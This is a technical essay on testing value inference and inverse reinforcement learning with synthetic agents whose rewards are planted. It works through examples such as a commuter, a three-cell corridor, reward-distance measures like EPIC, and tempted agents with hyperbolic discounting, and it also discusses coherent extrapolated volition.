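# Testing value inference on synthetic agents with planted values

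## How values are inferred, and why the inference is tested on agents built for the purpose

Value inference means working out what an agent values from its behaviour, its statements or its internal workings. The agent may be a driver, a shopper, an animal or a computer program. Computer scientists mostly use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that goes back to a proposal by Stuart Russell in 1998 and a paper by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. Economists had studied much the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and finds that they have arrived at very similar mathematics.

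To test a method for inferring values, researchers often build an artificial agent and give it values they have chosen, called planted values. They withhold these values from the method, then compare its output with them. The practice developed in small simulated worlds and now extends to language models.

These methods have already had some success with people, so testing them on artificial agents may seem odd. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a team that inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

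A helicopter that flies well is good evidence that the inferred preferences were useful, but much weaker evidence that they were the pilot's own. Confirming that would require a correct list of what the pilot cared about and how much, and no such list exists for any human being. The pilot could write a list, but people misjudge and misreport their motives, so it would be one more piece of evidence to interpret. Researchers can also usefully check whether the inferred preferences predict choices the method has not seen, though different values can lead to the same choices, so a good prediction doesn't settle which values are the true ones. An artificial agent with planted values provides ground truth, a known correct answer to compare with the method's output.

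### Rewards, policies and planners

A commuter is standing on a station platform at eight in the morning. The train in front of her is packed. Another train, with free seats, will come in twenty minutes, and either ride takes twenty minutes.

A state describes her situation, including the place, the time and how full the train is. An action is something she can do there, in this case board or wait. Her reward function gives each state or action a number for how much she values it. Suppose every ten minutes of waiting or riding subtracts one point, and a ride in a packed carriage subtracts one more. Then boarding now comes to −3 (twenty minutes and a crowd), and waiting comes to −4 (forty minutes and a seat).

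Her policy is the rule that determines what she does in each state. The planner is whatever turns her reward function into that policy, including its biases and errors. A commuter who plans well boards the packed train. Her neighbour has the same reward function but always expects the next train within five minutes, so he estimates the reward for waiting at −2.5 and waits.

Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. (The commuter example omits discounting.) Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward. In IRL, as Arora and Doshi formally define it, the task is instead to find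 the reward function that best explains a record of which actions the agent took in which states, given the rest of the decision process.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of commuters to explain why inferring values can be more useful than copying a policy. When a city shuts down a train line, people choose new routes according to how much they mind slowness, cost and crowding. Their old habits are a poor guide to where they will go, but their preferences still apply, so a transport planner who knows those preferences can work out the new routes in advance.

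### The Boltzmann-rational rule

"Best explains" needs a rule that connects rewards with actions. If the method assumed that the commuter always takes the best action, a single morning on which she waited would refute the correct reward function. The most common remedy is to treat her as Boltzmann-rational. Such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

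$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The sum in the denominator covers all the actions available to the agent, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. At β = 0, the commuter is equally likely to board or wait. At β = 1, with boarding worth −3 and waiting −4, she boards on about 73 mornings in 100, and at β = 3 on about 95. The agent's mistakes are random, and it makes those that lose more reward less often.

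Inference uses the formula in reverse, working from choices back to rewards. Suppose an observer who does not know her reward function sees her board on 73 mornings and wait on 27. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so if β is 1, boarding must be worth about one point more to her than waiting. Practical methods do this for thousands of states at once, often by searching for the reward function that makes the whole record of choices most probable.

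*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) credits the rule to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work, and *Human irrationality* (2021) calls it the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers have applied it to direct comparisons between options and to things people say, as well as to actions.

The Boltzmann rule has quite different justifications. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from a person who settles for a result that is good enough on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann rule is the one that adds no further assumptions about her (technically, it has maximum entropy). Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the commuter always does what is best for her, but that the observer misses some of what she sees, such as a free seat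 at the far end of the carriage. If these unseen influences follow a certain probability distribution, her choices look to the observer exactly like those of a Boltzmann-rational person. An economist would therefore see no mistakes in the 27 mornings of waiting, while an IRL researcher using the same formula would usually count them as mistakes.

Neither story shows that people actually follow the rule. As *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* objects, the formula depends only on how good an action is, not on how hard that is to work out, so it predicts the same choices from a commuter whether the timetable is clear or baffling. An inference method with the wrong model of how people plan will tend to mistake their planning errors for evidence of what they value. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) goes further and argues that if the rule cannot explain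 human behaviour even when the reward is known, it cannot be used to infer the correct reward from behaviour.

### The planted-value test

With an artificial commuter, a researcher can find out how much damage such assumptions do. The test has six steps.

1. Choose a reward function. The designer writes the weights down: one point for every ten minutes, one point for a packed carriage.
2. Choose a planner. It may be Boltzmann-rational, or it may have a deliberate flaw. *Human irrationality* makes flawed planners by altering single terms in the standard calculation of value. A change to the discount factor gives a short-sighted agent, and a change to the probabilities of outcomes gives an optimist.
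3. Generate behaviour. The agent lives through as many simulated mornings as the designer likes, and the program records each state and action.
4. Hide the reward function. The inference method gets the record and, as a rule, a description of the environment.
5. Run the inference. The method returns its best estimate of the reward function.
6. Score the estimate against the planted reward function.

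The test is about as easy as it can be when the planner from step 2 is the one the method assumes in step 5. If the agent is an optimist but the method assumes it is Boltzmann-rational, the method is misspecified, meaning that its model of the agent is false, and the score shows how much the false assumption harms the inference.

Arora and Doshi score an inferred reward function by comparing outcomes. They run both the agent's own policy and the policy based on the inferred reward function, measure both by the true reward function, and take the difference. They call this inverse learning error. A plainer name is policy loss, meaning the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the planted one. They reject subtracting one set of reward values from the other, because doubling every reward would count as an error even though it leaves the best policy unchanged, while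 two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. They also reject simply counting the states in which the inferred reward function leads to the wrong action, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the whole task.

Suppose the method infers that the artificial commuter cares only about time and loses half a point for every ten minutes. Boarding is then worth −1 and waiting −2. The gap is one point, as it is under her planted values, so the estimate fits her choices equally well (she boards on 73 mornings and waits on 27), and the policy loss on the present timetable is zero. If the railway then adds trains, so that the next one with free seats is five minutes away, waiting becomes the better choice under her planted values, at −2.5 against −3 for boarding. Under the inferred reward function, boarding still scores higher, at −1 against −1.25,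 so anyone who uses it to choose for her will leave her half a point worse off every morning.

So a tester has to choose which environment to score a method in, as well as how to score it. Tran and colleagues train their method in one environment and measure the loss after the environment has changed. This is the more demanding choice, and the one that matters for their closed train line. Their experiments also show that the practice continues in 2026, since they use synthetic environments whose true rewards they know.

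Computing policy loss requires the true reward function, a drawback that Arora and Doshi note in passing. Researchers can use policy loss to guide the development of a method, but not to measure how wrong the finished method is about a real commuter, whose true reward function is unknown.

### Parameter recovery

Psychologists and neuroscientists run the same kind of test, which they call parameter recovery. They fit mathematical models to people's choices to estimate, say, how fast someone learns, and they too cannot look up the true value. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the procedure as simulating data with known parameter values, fitting the model to the simulated data, and comparing the fitted values with the known ones.

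In Wilson and Collins's worked example, a simulated player makes 1,000 choices between two slot machines, one of which pays out 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. After each play, the player shifts its estimate of that machine's worth by a fraction α of the gap between the payout and the estimate. It chooses between the machines by the Boltzmann rule. Wilson and Collins drew values of α and β at random, simulated the player, estimated both values from its choices, and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimates matched the true values fairly well, and for β the match was best between 1 and 10. Players with a very large β nearly always pick the machine they rate higher, so they behave almost identically and their choices reveal little about the exact value of β.

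The test can also show that a method finds things that are not there. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, suggest simulating an agent that learns at different speeds for itself and for another person, and then one that learns at the same speed for both. A sound method should find a difference in the first agent and none in the second. They add that researchers have only recently recognized the importance of such checks, and that a few years earlier most studies, including their own, did not routinely run them.

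A related check tests whether fitting can identify the right kind of agent as well as the right parameter values. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, a study of adults and adolescents, used each of nine rival models to generate the choices of 132 simulated participants, then fitted all nine models to each set of choices to see whether the model that had generated them ranked first. In IRL terms, this is close to testing whether a method can recover the planner.

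Wilson and Collins warn against reading too much into successful recovery. They call it a best-case scenario because the data came from the same model the researcher fitted, and whatever goes on in a human mind is probably far more complex. A method that fails even under these conditions is unlikely to work on real people, while success justifies testing it under harder ones.

### What a person values now and what he would value on reflection

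All of this concerns what an agent values now. Some plans for using inferred values require more than that, which takes a different kind of step.

Consider a man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and wants to quit. A perfect method of value inference would find the craving, the wish to be rid of it, and the strength of each. It would not settle what he would want after he had studied the medical evidence, lived for a year without cigarettes and thought at length about the kind of life he was after. He might want to quit more firmly than ever. He might instead decide that the wish to quit was mostly embarrassment in front of his children, and that one cigarette in the evening suits him well. Idealization is the move from what an agent values now to what it would value under better conditions, such as fuller information and longer reflection. (Philosophers disagree about which conditions count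 as better.)

Some corrections to a person's choices leave their values unchanged. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. An observer who has inferred that Fred wants the diamond only needs to know where it is to hand him the right box. The smoker's case is harder because, as Yudkowsky writes, "We may want things we don't want to want," and reflection may change the values themselves.

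Yudkowsky also considers a version of Fred's case that has no easy answer. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of learning before he could answer, and he would have to face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expects that Fred would reach different answers depending on how those years went. Today's Fred might not even recognize the future Freds who gave those answers.

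Coherent extrapolated volition, described in Yudkowsky's essay of the same name, is the best-known plan that needs both value inference and idealization. It is a proposed goal for an extremely powerful AI system. The system would model what people want now, work out what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wished to be, and act on the wishes that then agreed. Yudkowsky did not claim to know what this process would produce, and wrote, "I cannot tell you specifically the right answer."

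His supporters regard this as an advantage. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, argues that people who disagree about values can still agree on a procedure while nobody knows its result. But not knowing the result also makes errors hard to spot. Yudkowsky considered letting the programmers look at the result before acting on it. He noted that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he thought their horror would not have shown that anything had gone wrong. Arbital adds that a programmer who refuses to look may run a faulty program.

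Planting values in an agent can get around this kind of ignorance about what the agent values now, because the designer knows exactly which values were built in. The thesis to examine is that this doesn't work for idealization, because nobody can plant the right answer to what the agent would want on reflection.

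## Small worlds in which the reward is known

Since the first IRL algorithms, researchers have tested them by planting a reward and trying to recover it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed three methods and tried them in simulated worlds whose rewards they had chosen.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the programmer Shaz-5 rebuilds the paper's first world, a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, which ends its journey and is the only square with a reward. It can move in any of the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The algorithm receives the agent's policy for all 25 squares and the probability that each action leads to each square, and has to infer the reward for every square.

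### Why one policy fits many rewards

Many different rewards can explain the same behavior. If every square is worth zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward solves the problem as stated. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue for all three of their methods.

An even smaller world, a corridor of three cells, shows how large the surplus is. In each period the agent collects the reward of the cell it is in, then either stays or steps right (in cell 3 both actions leave it where it is). The discount factor is 0.9, so a point in the next period is worth 0.9 of a point now. The planted reward is (0, 0, 1), so only cell 3 gives any reward.

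An agent that stays in cell 3 collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. From cell 2 it can get 9, because it arrives one period later, and from cell 1 it can get 8.1. So it walks right and stays at the end.

Ng and Russell proved exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Let a₁ be the action the agent takes and a any alternative. Then the policy is optimal if and only if

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

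for every alternative. R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and each matrix P holds the probabilities of moving between states under one action. The middle factor turns rewards into long-run values, as in the sum that gave 10 for cell 3. The first factor compares the value of the place the agent's action leads to with the value of the place the alternative leads to. The agent's action must never come out worse.

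In the corridor, this reduces to two conditions. The reward in cell 3 must be at least the reward in cell 2, and the reward in cell 1 must be no more than 0.1 times the reward in cell 2 plus 0.9 times the reward in cell 3. The planted reward meets both conditions, but so do (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (0.5, 0, 1). The last of these describes an agent that likes cell 1 but leaves it because it likes cell 3 more.

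Some of these alternatives are harmless. Multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies the value of every plan by 5, so the best plan stays the best. A less obvious harmless change is potential-based shaping. Give each cell a number called its potential, and at every move add 0.9 times the potential of the cell the agent enters and subtract the potential of the cell it leaves. (Staying put counts as leaving a cell and entering it again.)

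With potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for the three cells, the agent now earns 0.9 for stepping out of cell 1, 0.8 for stepping out of cell 2 and 0.8 for each period in cell 3. It loses 0.1 for each period it stays in cell 2. Its total from cell 1 is still 8.1, although anyone reading these rewards would conclude that the agent values moving for its own sake. The potential that each move adds is subtracted by the next, so over a long enough run the changes to the rewards sum to minus the potential of the starting cell. The agent can't affect that amount, so its choices are the same as before.

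Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine the two changes in one definition. Two reward functions are equivalent if

$$R_B = \lambda R_A + \gamma\Phi' - \Phi$$

for some positive number λ and some choice of potentials, where Φ is the potential of the state the agent leaves and Φ′ that of the state it enters. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for every starting point and every set of transition probabilities. The converse is nearly as strong. Anything else one might add to a reward will, for some reward and some world, change which policies are optimal.

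It follows that nobody can find out by watching a perfectly rational agent, in however many worlds, whether it enjoys the walk or the arrival. The designer knows, because the designer wrote the numbers, but it would be unfair to mark a method down for missing a fact that leaves no trace in the data. The reward (0.5, 0, 1) is a different matter. It fits the behaviour in this corridor and would come apart from the planted reward in another one. (Unknown biases in the planner add further ambiguity, of a more damaging kind.)

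### What Ng and Russell added

Requiring the agent's policy to be the only optimal one excludes the all-zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, as Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper. Ng and Russell instead added two preferences. For each state, they take the gap between the value of the agent's action and the value of the next-best action. They then look for the reward that maximizes the sum of these gaps minus a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards. (This λ is unrelated to the scaling factor above.) They also cap the size of any single reward, since otherwise repeatedly doubling the rewards would keep doubling the gaps.

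The first preference favours rewards under which the agent's choices are clearly right. The second is a penalty that favours simple rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this kind of penalty tends to leave only a few states with any reward.

In the corridor, with a cap of 1, the sum of the gaps is 1.71 times the reward of cell 3, minus 0.81 times that of cell 2, minus 0.9 times that of cell 1. With no penalty, the best answer is (−1, −1, 1), which describes an agent that dislikes the first two cells. With λ between 0.9 and 1.71, a negative reward for either of those cells would add more to the penalty than to the gaps, so the answer is (0, 0, 1), the planted reward. Above 1.71, the same is true of any nonzero reward, and the answer is (0, 0, 0). Ng and Russell found that such a threshold exists in general, and Vaidyanath reports their advice to set λ just below it.

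The method recovers the planted reward perfectly, but this success depends heavily on which reward was planted. Had the designer planted (0.5, 0, 1), the agent would have walked the same way, and the method would again have returned (0, 0, 1). The behaviour rules out many rewards, and the penalty selects a sparse one from those that remain, so the match will be close if the planted reward is also sparse. The five-by-five grid favours the method in this way because it has only one rewarded square, and Shaz-5 reports that the recovered reward there closely approximated the true one.

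The mountain car problem is harder. A car has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it gets there. The car's position and velocity vary continuously, so the algorithm can't return a list with one number per state. Instead, it constructs the reward as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position and searches for the weights. The observed policy may not be exactly optimal under any such reward, so Ng and Russell let the algorithm violate the optimality condition, with a penalty that counts each violation double. According to Shaz-5, the result captures the structure of the true reward. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a student paper that compares three IRL methods, describes it as really close.

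For the third world, Ng and Russell made the grid continuous and gave the algorithm only sample journeys, not the agent's policy. The agent moves about a unit square in noisy steps of 0.2 and receives a reward of 1 in a smaller square in one corner. The algorithm starts a list with a random policy and looks for a reward under which the observed journeys score higher than that policy. It then computes the best policy for that reward, adds this policy to the list, and looks for a new reward under which the observed journeys score higher than every policy on the list. The process repeats until the experimenter is satisfied. Shaz-5 calls the solutions reasonable.

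"Closely", "really close" and "reasonable" are qualitative judgments. Quantifying closeness turned out to be a research problem in its own right.

### How far off is a wrong answer?

The ordinary distance between the planted and estimated numbers, the obvious measure of error, is misleading in the corridor. The estimate (0, 0, 5) is 4 away from the planted reward, yet an agent that follows it behaves perfectly. The estimate (0, 1, 0.9) is only about 1 away, but an agent that follows it walks to cell 2 and stops, because under that estimate staying there forever is worth 10, while going on to cell 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9, or 9.1. Measured by the planted reward, this agent collects nothing and loses the 8.1 available from cell 1.

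Policy loss gets both cases right, which is why Arora and Doshi recommend it. It also suits a tester who doesn't mind whether the method has found the true reward. Pieter Abbeel and Ng took that position in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but its policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under that reward. It does this by matching the expert's totals for each feature that the reward depends on. If a learner drives at the same speed as the expert, with the same number of lane changes and collisions, both earn the same total reward, whatever weight the expert gives to each feature.

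Gleave and colleagues trace the practice of judging a reward by the policy it produces back to Ng and Russell. They object that it takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a policy for every estimate. It can also reject a good estimate, since a poor result may come from the training rather than the reward, and it can accept a bad one, as it did with the artificial commuter on the old timetable.

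The estimate (0.5, 0, 1) would also pass, since its policy loss in the corridor is zero. But suppose the door to cell 3 starts to stick, so that only one push in ten gets through. Under the planted reward, the agent should still go to cell 2 and push, since cell 1 offers nothing. Under the estimated reward, a steady half point in cell 1 is now slightly better, so the agent stays there and loses about 4.3 points. A tester could discover this by trying the sticky door, but would have to think of that test first.

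Gleave and colleagues therefore went back to comparing rewards directly, with a distance designed to ignore harmless differences. They call it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, and it has two stages. The first removes any shaping by converting each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(R) = R + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma M$$

Here R is the reward for a move from state s to state s′, m(s) is the average reward for leaving s by a random action for a random state, and M is the average of m over all states. If shaping raises the reward for entering a state, it lowers the rewards for leaving that state by a corresponding amount, and the averages capture this change and cancel it. In the corridor, the formula reduces to 0.9 times the amount by which the reward of the cell the agent enters exceeds the average of the three cells.

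The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the factor of 5 has no effect. The distance ranges from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1. With all transitions weighted equally, the three estimates have the following distances.

| Estimate | Ordinary distance | Policy loss from cell 1 | EPIC distance |
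|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5) | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| (0, 1, 0.9) | 1.0 | 8.1 | 0.54 |

EPIC ranks the estimates sensibly and signals a possible problem with (0.5, 0, 1) that policy loss in the original corridor does not. It is undefined for the all-zero reward because correlation with a constant is undefined. Policy loss is little better there, since it can be anything from 0 to 8.1 depending on how the agent breaks ties.

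Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the policy loss that is proportional to the EPIC distance, so the possible loss shrinks to zero as the distance does. The limit holds even in environments the tester has never tried, provided the chosen transitions cover what the agent does there. At larger distances it can be very loose. For (0, 1, 0.9) it is more than a hundred times the 8.1 points at stake, so it rules out no possible loss. No distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because even the worst estimate causes no loss where the agent's actions have no effect.

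Researchers also disagree about which transitions to include. Equal weighting in the corridor includes a jump from cell 1 to cell 3, which cannot happen. Gleave and colleagues include such moves on purpose because they may be possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function is never trained on impossible moves, so its values for them are inaccurate and distort the comparison. That objection seems right for a neural network that extrapolates wildly, but matters less when the reward function is a list of three numbers. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related practical problem of comparing reward functions with samples of only a few transitions.

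*STARC* (2023), short for standardised reward comparison, turns the idea into a family of measures that remove shaping, rescale the rewards to a common size and then compute the distance between them, with several options at each stage. For a fixed environment, these measures give both lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a large distance proves that loss can occur in that environment.

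Like policy loss, all these measures need the planted reward. For cases without one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the estimates with each other, on the grounds that if several methods produce similar rewards, they are more likely to be correct. This is reasonable so long as the methods differ in their assumptions, but methods that share a false assumption about the agent may well agree on the same wrong reward.

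### The same test today

The planted-reward test is now routine enough to appear in a beginners' tutorial. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the imitation software library, runs the test in a small world called Cliffworld and ends by comparing the learned reward with the true one.

The software package econirl, which combines methods from economics and IRL, comes with a more demanding set of tests. Its *Simulation Studies* lists seven. In one, a manager decides in each period whether to keep a bus engine or replace it, a problem from a 1987 paper by Rust. In others, drivers cross a network of 25 junctions, or shoppers stock up when the price is low. One study plants two types of viewer with different tastes in the same audience. A method that assumes a single type matches the tastes of only one, while a method that allows for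 multiple types separates the viewers and matches both.

econirl's *Simulation Study* of one IRL method sets out what the method is allowed to see: the behaviour, the transition probabilities and the list of eight features that the reward depends on, but not their weights. Handing over the list of features is generous help. The method only has to find out how much the agent cares about each thing, while somebody watching a commuter on a platform would have to guess what the things are.

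The grid world in the collection, econirl's *Gridworld navigation*, derives from Ng and Russell's. It has 64 squares, and the agent can move in four directions or stay put. The planted reward has three weights: −0.1 for each step, 10 for reaching the goal in the far corner, and a small penalty that grows with the distance to the goal. Five hundred Boltzmann-rational agents start in the same corner and make 20 choices each, so the data contain very little about squares off the usual routes.

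The score is the distance between the estimated and the true choice probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. Two methods from economics scored 0.0004 and 0.0081. Four IRL methods, on what econirl calls the home turf of their tradition, scored between 0.22 and 0.62. Those averages cover only three runs each, and a single collapsed run accounts for part of one IRL method's bad result, so the ranking should be read with some caution. Even for the near-perfect scores, econirl does not report the underlying weights, because it considers them not identifiable, meaning that the choices do not fix them uniquely.

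The step charge and the distance charge are the same for every action the agent could take in a given square, so they cancel when it compares immediate payoffs. That cancellation is the explanation offered, but it leaves out that the agent also looks ahead, and that a move towards the goal leads to a square with a lower distance charge. The distance charge therefore affects the agent's choices, just as the reward in the corridor determines everything the agent does there, even though it too depends only on the cell. The effect is slight because the distance charge changes by less than a hundredth of a point from one square to the next.

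Shaping better explains the result for the other two weights. An agent that loses 0.1 for every step until it reaches the goal has the same incentives as one that loses nothing for steps and gets a somewhat larger bonus at the end. The two rewards differ by a potential that has one value at the goal and another everywhere else. They produce the same choice probabilities whether agents follow the Boltzmann rule or are perfectly rational, so observing a million agents instead of 500 would not help tell them apart.

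Whether this matters depends on how the estimate will be used. In most of its studies, econirl also changes the environment after fitting, by altering a payoff or the transition probabilities or by penalizing an action, and measures the resulting loss. It omits these measurements on the grid, on the grounds that carrying an unidentified reward into a new setting is not meaningful. For the step charge and the bonus, this is partly too strict. If a wall is put across the grid, both versions of the agent will take the same detour, provided the journey still ends at the goal. But doubling the step charge would make the agent hurry in the version where the charge is 0.1 and change nothing in the version where it is zero.

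## Agents planted with temptation and false beliefs

The agents in the previous section's small worlds either planned well or made random mistakes. People also repeat the same mistakes. If a man smokes every day and regrets it every day, a method that allows only for random mistakes will infer that he likes smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to avoid this error in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* by modelling agents that can be tempted or misinformed, and inferring an agent's values and flaws at the same time.

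The misinformed agents resemble Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the wrong box because he is mistaken about where the diamond is. Modeling temptation requires some arithmetic.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The agent in the three-cell corridor discounted exponentially, so each extra period of waiting took away a tenth of what a reward was still worth. Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting instead, which multiplies a reward by

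$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where d is the delay and k sets how strongly the agent discounts. With k = 1, putting a reward off from today until tomorrow halves its worth, but putting it off from day 30 to day 31 takes away only about 3 per cent of what is left. Such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

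An exponential discounter never does this, because a day's delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction whenever the day falls. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that every other form of discounting can produce such reversals. They also cite much behavioural research in which the hyperbolic curve fits people's behaviour better than the exponential one. But the economists Strack and Taubinsky argue that the reversals researchers most commonly observe do not rule out consistent preferences.

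### Alice and Beth

Evans and colleagues put their agents in a grid with several places to eat. One agent, Alice, takes the shortest path to the Vegetarian Cafe. The path leads past a donut shop, and she eats there.

Suppose k = 1, a donut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the cafe 10. When she sets out, the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe five. (Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later, so that some food can be especially tempting at close range. One number each is enough here.)

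| Steps to the donut shop | Discounted value of the donut | Discounted value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 3.33 |

At the start Alice slightly prefers the cafe, so she heads for it. After one step she values the two equally, and at the shop's door she strongly prefers the donut. Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a Naive agent. She plans as if her later self will weigh things as she does now, so she doesn't foresee that she will prefer the donut.

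Beth is a Sophisticated agent, meaning she correctly predicts her own future choices. She knows that if she takes Alice's route, she will end up with a donut. Suppose a seven-step route to the cafe avoids the shop. If the cafe is worth 10, that route is worth 1.25 to her at the start, less than the 1.5 for the donut, so she knowingly gives up on the cafe and goes for the donut. If the cafe is worth 14, the long route is worth 1.75 and she takes it. Alice, who also values the cafe at 14, would still take the route past the shop and give in, because at the shop door the cafe is worth only 4.67 to her.

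Knowing that an agent discounts hyperbolically isn't enough to predict how it will behave. Skalse and Abate show this with an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, working out has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards is 30. On the first day, with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10, or 1. Once the agent has the membership, working out is worth −16 + 15, or −1. A Naive agent therefore buys the membership but doesn't work out, while a Sophisticated agent never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" agent, which sticks to whatever it wanted at the start, so it buys the membership and works out.

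Formally, Evans and colleagues' agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with a noise parameter α in the place of β, and it values an action a in state s at delay d as

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

U is the undiscounted utility, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. A Naive agent predicts its next choice using delay d + 1, as if it will still discount relative to today. A Sophisticated agent predicts it using delay 0, the delay it will actually use when it makes that choice.

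### From the walk back to the values

To the inference method, a candidate agent is a combination of five things: its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, its discount strength k, its noise α, and its type (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated). Evans and colleagues start with uniform probabilities over a bounded range for each. They divide the continuous quantities into a grid of values and go through the combinations. For each one they compute how likely such an agent would be to take the observed walk. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a probability for every combination:

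$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the whole combination. Because the method infers everything jointly, a conclusion about one part of the agent depends on the others.

In Alice's walk, for example, the grid contains a second branch of the donut shop, a little nearer to her starting point. She should have gone there if she simply wanted a donut, or kept walking if she simply wanted the cafe. The method can therefore explain her walk only if her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut on the way. In the worked example, which leaves out the nearer branch, the cafe has to be worth between 9 and 18 if k = 1, there is no noise and the donut is worth 6.

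Beth's detour limits the possible values in much the same way. For her to take the seven-step route, the cafe must be worth between 12 and 18, since above 18 she could walk past the donut shop without giving in to temptation. A larger k would raise both limits, so the method can't determine the cafe's utility without also estimating how strongly she discounts.

A false belief could also explain Beth's long route. Suppose the route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, which she may not know. Perhaps she wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. The method gives this explanation weight only for agents that probably believed the shop was open. If an agent knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of whether the agent wanted noodles.

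Evans and colleagues then apply the method to three observations of one agent, which eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once. The method gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that the agent prefers the cafe, whereas simply counting its choices would suggest that it prefers donuts.

The reason is that Beth took a detour on her only trip to the cafe. An agent that preferred donuts would have taken that route only through a series of unlikely mistakes. An agent that prefers the cafe but is open to temptation has a reason both to take the detour and to stop at the donut shop when it is close by, which explains all three walks with little noise. But this explanation works only if the utilities and the discounting fall within a fairly narrow range, and an erratic donut lover remains possible. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, a probability of 0.59 means that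 the three walks favour the cafe by only about 1.4 to 1. That probability rises when Evans and colleagues make high noise less probable initially. A method that leaves out time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts, treats the detour as noise, and makes vague predictions about what the agent will do next.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, in the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, illustrate the advantage in prediction with a procrastinator. Suppose a job has a utility of −1 on the day the agent does it and 2.5 the day after. With k = 1, doing it today is worth −1 + 1.25, or 0.25, and doing it tomorrow is worth −0.5 + 0.83, or 0.33. A Naive agent therefore plans to do it tomorrow, and makes the same plan every day until the last. It does the job on the last day, because 0.25 is better than nothing.

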